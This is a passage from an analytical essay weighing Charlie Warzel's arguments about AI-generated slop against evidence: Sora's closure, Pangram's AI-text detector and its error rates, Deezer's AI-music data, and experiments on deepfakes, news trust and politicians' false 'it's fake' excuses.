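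OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026, less than seven months after the launch, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. It set 24 September as the end date for other developers' access to the model. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported in March that the app had been popular only briefly and was using a lot of scarce computing power, while OpenAI wanted to concentrate on business products.

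In October, The Information published *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*, which Yang (2026) summarized for the Chinese site DoNews in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*. OpenAI was negotiating to pass Sora to a start-up whose founders include the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, Sora's former research lead. They hoped to sell it as a tool for professional film-makers, but the two sides had not agreed terms.

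Vibes grew, although Thompson thought it had lost. eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone 'Vibes' App to Compete With OpenAI's Sora* (2026) reported in February that Meta was testing it as a separate app. The first version went to Brazil and Mexico, according to Social Media Today, and Meta claimed "strong early traction". A Meta help page describes Vibes apps and websites where anyone can see the clips users post.

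None of this proves Warzel right. OpenAI closed Sora largely because it was expensive to run, which doesn't tell us whether making videos with it was good for people. But the outcome is awkward for Thompson, who hoped the app would turn everyone into a creator. It has gone, and if it returns it will be for people who already know how to make films.

### The LinkedIn post and the smoke detector

By May 2026 Warzel was making more distinctions between uses of AI. When Peter Kafka asked him whether anybody should care if a company's head of sales has ChatGPT write a LinkedIn post, he said it depends, according to StationLM's transcript. He said "who cares?" about a chief executive who runs a post through ChatGPT. He found it plausible that most marketing copy and other low-stakes writing would soon combine human ideas with AI wording. This position is very different from "all humanity", although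 the two can be reconciled if people don't read a sales manager's LinkedIn posts for the craft.

He objects to content that people have AI invent from nothing, with as little effort as possible. His example was a website set up to collect advertising money that publishes an AI-written list of the ten best smoke detectors. The list drowns out the people who tested smoke detectors, and a reader may end up with one that malfunctions. He said slop matters when it is "choking out the usefulness of the Internet". He objected in the same way to self-styled business gurus who ask a chatbot for dozens of tweets to sell a class, and he thought the same method could easily be used for political propaganda.

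The smoke detector list is a much better example than Sora because its failure isn't a matter of taste. The list implies that somebody compared the products, and nobody did. It would be just as dangerous if a freelancer had written it without comparing them. So the distinction Warzel wants is between checked and unchecked work, and AI matters because it makes unchecked work almost free to produce.

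Kafka objected that all this sounded like "an acceleration of stuff we already had". Macedonians were writing fake posts during the 2016 election, and Google's product searches had been full of rubbish for years without Google doing much about it. He had also repeatedly asked Neal Mohan, who runs YouTube, about the problem since the AI boom began in 2023. According to Kafka, Mohan answered that YouTube promotes videos based on whether people like them, regardless of whether AI made them. Kafka did not know if Mohan believed this, but he saw some logic in it.

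Warzel agreed that people consumed plenty of low-quality material before chatbots. He blamed the platforms for giving up any editorial role, which he thinks they had done completely by late 2024. In his view, setting standards is a hassle and gets executives called before Congress, while it is easier and often more profitable to "let it rip." He compared the result to London in the industrial revolution, where people let smoke blacken the sky even though it was entirely foreseeable.

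This answer to Kafka is only half convincing. Google's results were bad long before late 2024, and Kafka pointed out that the platforms have been reluctant to tell people what they should like since they began. But Warzel could have pressed harder on Mohan's rule. Whether people like something is a reasonable test for a comedy sketch but useless for a list of smoke detectors, because readers can be happy with a bad list and not discover the problem until there is a fire. Even for comedy, as Warzel warned, a view may mean only that someone paused for two seconds.

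### Badges for humans

Warzel expects a reaction against AI content. He told Kafka that ordinary people don't enjoy discovering that something they took for real is fake, and he can imagine platforms deciding that it's worthwhile to separate AI content from the rest. Some already argue that although slop is hard to identify, they could identify real people who make good work and give them a badge. Thompson, a fan of AI video, had a similar thought. He found Vibes relaxing because all of it was AI, whereas on other feeds he had to keep working out what was real.

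A badge of this kind would confirm who somebody is, but not how they work. Sora asked users to record a short video to verify their identity, and then put their likenesses into invented scenes. The owner of the smoke-detector site is presumably a verifiable human too. Warzel spoke of people "who are making good stuff", but somebody at the platform would have to decide what is good, a job the platforms were happy to give up.

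It is also unclear whether people want AI content. The writer Patrick McKenzie, in *How AI detection actually works, with Pangram's Max Spero*, says that people who compare AI and human writing consistently prefer the AI's, though he names no study. Warzel says that AI content polls badly. These could both be true if people like the text but dislike learning where it came from. Kafka suggested that the market may already have a solution, in which human work becomes like farm-to-table food, available to those who know about it and can pay, while everyone else gets the free material. That may be tolerable for essays, but it is a poor way to distribute facts about fire safety.

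### Can software find the slop?

An AI detector is software that estimates whether AI made a text or image. In spring 2026, Warzel discussed AI detection on his podcast with Max Spero, co-founder of Pangram, whose detector is popular with journalists. JunkMan wrote up the episode for other Substack authors in *How does Pangram actually detect AI?*

Pangram detects AI writing with a trained model, not a list of suspicious words. The company starts with about a million documents by human writers and has chatbots produce a counterpart to each one. For a Yelp review of a Denny's restaurant, Spero told McKenzie, Pangram asks a chatbot for a five-star review of Denny's. It then trains the model to tell the human text from the chatbot's. Because the two texts share a subject and a form, the model has to learn differences in how they are written. Pangram adds difficult cases to the training data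 and, according to JunkMan, rebuilds the detector every three to six weeks to keep up with new chatbots. The detector classifies text as AI-generated, AI-assisted or human-written.

Spero thinks detection works because writing is a long series of small decisions, which people make inconsistently, while chatbots tend to make the same ones repeatedly. Researchers call this tendency mode collapse. As an example, he told McKenzie that everyone who asks ChatGPT where to have dinner in Brooklyn gets the same few restaurants. His explanation is probably the best support available for Warzel's October essay, because if a detector can recognize a chatbot's habits in a text, then the chatbot made many of the choices, even if a person is named as the author.

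A detector can mislabel human writing as AI (a false positive) or AI writing as human (a false negative). Spero puts Pangram's false-positive rate at one in 10,000. CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) cites an independent 2025 study by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, which found that both rates were "essentially zero" on medium-length to long passages. That finding doesn't cover very short texts, including many social media posts. Pangram also keeps rebuilding its model, so the version the Chicago researchers tested is no longer in use.

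Even a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 produces about a hundred false accusations for every million posts that humans write. An accusation is more likely to be right when AI writing is more common. If chatbots wrote ten out of 10,000 newsletters and Pangram caught all ten, it would also flag about one human-written newsletter, so roughly one accusation in eleven would be wrong. If chatbots wrote a thousand of the 10,000 and Pangram caught them all, fewer than one accusation in a thousand would be wrong.

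JunkMan compares Pangram favourably with HIV screening, which he roughly estimates gives one false positive in 1,000 tests, and notes that nobody calls those tests worthless. But doctors follow a positive screening result with a second, different test before they diagnose anyone. A writer whom Pangram has flagged can show people old drafts, if any exist, but may still not be believed.

This became a practical matter in the summer of 2026, when Substack agreed to let readers scan posts with Pangram. One critic quoted in CJR called the arrangement "guilty until proven human", and another thought the tool was good for "virtue signaling and witch hunts". Substack's co-founder Chris Best argued that having to wonder whether a post is real damages trust in writers, including those who use AI thoughtfully. But a scan can't tell whether a writer used AI thoughtfully. It would flag the chief executive's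 polished LinkedIn post, which Warzel doesn't mind, but not a list of smoke detectors that a person had made up.

Warzel had worried about a witch hunt when Spero described a browser extension that checks posts on Reddit, LinkedIn and X for AI-generated text. Kafka told him that it had "already started." Kafka said students at his children's high school, who had presumably written their own homework, were running it through AI checkers before handing it in and rewriting whatever was flagged, mostly by removing the dashes.

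## Does the evidence bear out his claims about trust and shared reality?

Students who rewrite their own homework to satisfy a detector are behaving much as Warzel would expect, but evidence from one high school doesn't establish how far the suspicion has spread. Researchers have measured several parts of his argument, and some could be right even if others are wrong. For example, a platform could fill up with AI content that nobody looks at, and a fake that fools nobody could still make people doubt the next real photograph.

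### Uploads and audiences

Some of the clearest figures on volume come from music, because the streaming service Deezer runs a detector on the tracks it receives. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports for the company that nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks arrive every day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. Yet they account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams. Deezer found that up to 85 percent of streams of these tracks were fraudulent in 2025, so many had no listener. If that rate still applied, real people's plays of AI music would be as little as 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams.

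So Warzel is right about the flood, at least in music, but most of it doesn't reach anyone. That is partly because Deezer removes AI tracks from its recommendations and leaves them out of its playlists. A service that promoted them freely would presumably find them a larger audience.

The small share of streams can also understate how many listeners have AI music in their collections. Deezer (2026) found that 43 percent of people who switch to it from other services already have at least one AI track in their playlists. If only three songs in a thousand were AI-made and they turned up at random, about 45 percent of people with 200 saved songs would have at least one. Most of them probably wouldn't notice. In a Deezer-commissioned survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 97 percent couldn't tell two AI songs from a real one in a blind test.

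None of this applies directly to the written web. A person saves hundreds of songs but may read only one page about smoke detectors, so a little junk at the top of the search results can do more harm than the same share of junk in a music catalogue.

Warzel warns against treating large numbers as proof of popularity. He told Kafka that "nobody really knows what everyone else is actually seeing", according to StationLM's transcript, and called online view counts "historically pretty shoddy". A piece of AI garbage with twelve million views may have been reposted by many people who said it was terrible and then forgot about it. He is right, and the point applies to his own hurricane essay, which used view counts in the millions to show how far the lies had spread. Still, somebody who scrolls past a hundred fakes without liking any of them could come away more suspicious of everything else in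 the feed.

### Do the fakes fool people?

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) examined 82,076 misleading posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025. Each had a Community Note, a user-written correction that X displays only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. The researchers used a language model to read the notes and identified 6,024 posts, or 7.3 percent, that contained AI-generated material according to a note. As with the hurricanes, most of the misleading posts were apparently made without AI.

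The AI posts spread more than the other misleading posts, even though they were harder to believe. After the researchers allowed for topic, type of media, account size and other differences, AI posts had about 16 percent more reposts, 19 percent more likes and 12 percent more views. The model rated 77 percent of them low in believability, against 62 percent of the other misleading posts. Nearly a fifth of the AI posts were entertainment, about twice the share among the others. Across the whole collection, more believable posts tended to get fewer likes and views. One would expect this if many people share fakes for reasons other than belief, so it fits Warzel's account of indifference much better than it fits mass deception.

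The same data bear on his assertion that the right has embraced AI fakes more than the left. On a scale from −1 for Democratic to +1 for Republican, based on the public figures people follow, users who wrote AI posts averaged 0.27 and users who wrote other misleading posts averaged 0.19. The gap is small, and the researchers could estimate partisanship for only about a third of the posts.

However, nobody asked X's users what they believed. The language model rated the posts' believability, and it had been told in advance that every post was misleading, though three human coders mostly agreed with it when they compared pairs of posts. The data leave out the most successful deceptions, because a fake that nobody questions never receives a note. They also end eight months before OpenAI released Sora 2.

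Indifference to whether an image is real has limits too. *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season* (Huo, 2024) reports that Senator Mike Lee of Utah deleted his post of the girl with the puppy after a Community Note identified the image as probably AI-generated. Amy Kremer, the one people quote, kept hers up.

People are easy to fool under test conditions. For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2026), Campante, Durante and colleagues showed about 8,500 readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper, three pairs of pictures and asked which were AI-generated. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would get 25 percent right. The readers got 28 percent right, and only about one in forty answered all three questions correctly. But the researchers wanted to show readers how hard the task is, and the quiz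 left out much of what people normally rely on, such as who posted the picture.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, think the source matters more than the quality of the fake. A poor smartphone video is credible if the BBC shares it, because people trust the BBC to have checked it, while a polished video from a stranger is not. They reviewed the elections of 2023 and 2024 and concluded that older forms of political influence had mattered more than AI. They had expected this because voters are hard to persuade. A meta-analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choices in general elections, and nine further experiments produced the same result. When researchers removed political ads from Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, they found no effect on turnout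 or on opinions of the candidates.

This is good evidence that fakes don't swing elections, but that isn't Warzel's main worry. It is much weaker evidence on whether fakes leave people with false beliefs about events. Someone could believe AI footage of Los Angeles in ruins and still vote as they had intended.

### Caution or distrust?

Doubt is healthy when it leads readers to stop believing fakes but go on believing genuine pictures. *Echoes of Doubt*, a study of AI literacy training, uses the term "truth discrimination" for the ability to tell genuine news from false. General distrust means believing less of both, and it can be worse than credulity when fakes are rare. Suppose someone sees 1,000 news pictures, of which 20 are fake. If a warning makes them ten percentage points less likely to believe each picture, they will disbelieve two more fakes and 98 more real pictures.

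The quiz in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* was half of an experiment that helps separate the two. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, the newspaper invited subscribers by email and a small share of its website visitors by pop-up window, and 17,199 people took part. The researchers randomly assigned about half to spot AI pictures. The others saw real pictures and had to identify the country each came from. The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. It lowered trust in news outlets and platforms by only 0.05. Campante and colleagues had put the fall at 0.1 in their 2025 working paper.

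After a quiz about fake pictures, readers trusted every source a little less, from the *Süddeutsche* and the public broadcasters to the tabloid *Bild*, X and TikTok. The declines were broadly similar in standard deviations. This looks like distrust, since the quiz gave readers no particular reason to think worse of a careful newspaper, although trust in the *Süddeutsche* fell only from about 2.91 to 2.89 on a scale that ends at 3.

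Their behaviour was more selective. People who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's pages about 2.5 percent more often over the next three days, and five months later their cancellation rate was about a third lower than the comparison group's.

Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Readers want accurate information, and the model uses a variance to measure how far each outlet's reports typically stray from the truth. AI fakes add Δ to the variance of most outlets, but a trustworthy outlet can check its material, so its variance rises by only αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1. Every outlet becomes less reliable, so trust falls everywhere. But the trustworthy outlet's variance rises by (1 − α)Δ less than its competitors', which gives its readers more reason to stay.

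The experiment supports Warzel's description of a low-grade suspicion and contradicts any forecast that trust will simply collapse. It is less informative about people who don't trust any newspaper. About 94 percent of participants were subscribers, and the extra visits came from heavy readers, while light readers didn't change their habits. The worry may also fade, since a survey of a different sample of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no effect on concern.

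Turning to trusted sources doesn't necessarily restore a shared reality either. Simon and Altay also expect people to turn to the sources they consider authoritative. One person may choose the *Süddeutsche* and another an influencer who thinks the government steers hurricanes, and both will feel more confident than before.

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from calling real evidence fake. They ran five online experiments with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a real, embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two from each party. In most of the experiments, some participants then saw no response, while others saw an invented statement in which the politician dismissed the story as false and misleading. One version of the statement stressed how hard it is to know what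 is true, and another tried to rally supporters against the politician's opponents.

When people had read about the scandal, both versions of the false claim raised support for the politician, by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations in the first experiment and its replication. In the first experiment, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent. When people had watched the scandal on video, three of the four comparisons showed no significant benefit. The false claims did not reduce general trust in the media.

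The evidence for Warzel's claims is mixed. Politicians can escape some blame by claiming that real evidence is fake, but this worked best against text, which people could always make up, so AI had little to do with it. Few study participants in 2021 and 2022 had probably seen a convincing fake video, which may be why the excuse usually failed against footage.

Falsely calling a real video a deepfake may work better now. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) presented people with video evidence of a potentially scandalous incident, followed by either the politician's false claim that it was a deepfake or an apology. People rated the politician's leadership ability higher after the false claim. But an apology admits guilt, whereas Schiff and colleagues compared the excuse with silence in their video experiments, so the different result may not be due to better AI.

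Simon and Altay suspect that AI adds little here, because politicians have always used whatever excuse was available, and an excuse's success depends on whether the audience wants to accept it. Warzel was struck by the audience's role in Minneapolis, where ordinary people dismissed a real video of Alex Pretti on their own. These experiments tested only what happens when a politician supplies the excuse.

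### Keeping old beliefs

Caulfield's idea that misinformation helps people maintain their beliefs is hard to test. If a false story keeps someone from changing their mind, a before-and-after survey will show no effect, just as it would if the story had no influence. To distinguish the two, researchers have to show everyone evidence against a belief, give only some of them a false reason to dismiss that evidence, and see who keeps the belief.

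Schiff and colleagues came close to doing this. Everyone in their experiments saw damaging evidence about a politician, and those who also received a false excuse were more supportive afterwards. That is probably the best support here for the idea of the justification machine. But the experiments don't show that an AI picture can have the same effect, because the excuse was a politician's written statement and the experiments measured support for a person rather than belief in, say, a stolen election.

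Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler object in *Beyond Credibility* that researchers often judge deception by whether a fake seems credible, which misses false beliefs and changed attitudes. An experiment covered in PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* gives their objection some support. Deepfakes made people think worse of the politicians in them even when viewers realized the videos were fake. Americans who watched a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi did not start supporting the Capitol riot, and seeing it twice damaged her reputation further without making its claims more believable. Most of the effects were temporary.

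This fits Warzel's remark that "feel is always greater than real" better than it fits Caulfield's theory, because a fake can apparently make people dislike someone for a few days even when they recognize that it's fake.

Research on fact-checking raises a harder problem for the idea of the justification machine. Huo mentions a study in which fact checks corrected Americans' beliefs about particular claims by Trump but did not change their views of him. If people can give up a false claim and stay loyal, their loyalty can't have depended on that claim. Warzel and Caulfield could answer that the internet will soon supply another rationale, which a short experiment would miss. Another study, however, found that fact checks did change how Australians felt about their politicians.

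Evidence on who looks for misinformation gives Warzel and Caulfield more support. Simon and Altay report in their review that people with unfavourable views of vaccines are much more likely to visit vaccine-sceptical websites, and that the people most susceptible to misinformation actively search for it. So Warzel and Caulfield's "evidence foragers" do exist. But Simon and Altay also cite research that finds most exposure to false and inflammatory content within a narrow fringe, while Warzel and Caulfield describe a habit of people in general.

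### Demand, leaders and software

Simon and Altay see the importance of demand as a reason to worry less about AI. More supply makes a difference only if people want more falsehood than they can already get, and the internet has never run short of it. An old photograph with a new caption or a plain lie is good enough for most purposes. They think politicians' readiness to lie and break other norms mattered much more in the recent elections than AI did. Eddie Perez, a former Twitter employee who works on confidence in elections, similarly told Huo that generative AI was "only one of many different tools", no worse than the rest but not benign.

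Warzel accepts much of this, since he already blames willing audiences and lenient platforms. He told Kafka that people had learned from Trump's behaviour that "shamelessness is a superpower" and that a powerful enough story can beat reality. His example, which did not depend on AI, was the stock market during the Iran war. He said it rallied when Trump posted that he would reopen a shipping strait, even though Trump had done nothing to make that happen.

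Simon and Altay disagree with Warzel about what will happen as realistic fakes become easier to make. They admit that propagandists may abandon crude fakes once a convincing one takes minutes to make, but they leave open whether this will persuade anyone. They also argue that alarm about AI and elections could reduce trust. The German experiment gives this argument some support, because the newspaper's quiz about fakes lowered readers' trust without deceiving them about the news. Warzel's essays could also lower trust and, if the comparison holds, may help *The Atlantic* keep its subscribers.

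The weak point in the sceptics' case is its reliance on reputation. Simon and Altay write that being caught misleading people with AI would be "a death sentence" for most news sources, which is plausible for a newspaper. The White House, however, showed no embarrassment over its doctored picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong. The sceptics can fairly reply that the fault lies with the politicians, not the software. But they also expect people to protect themselves by judging the source, which in this case was the government.
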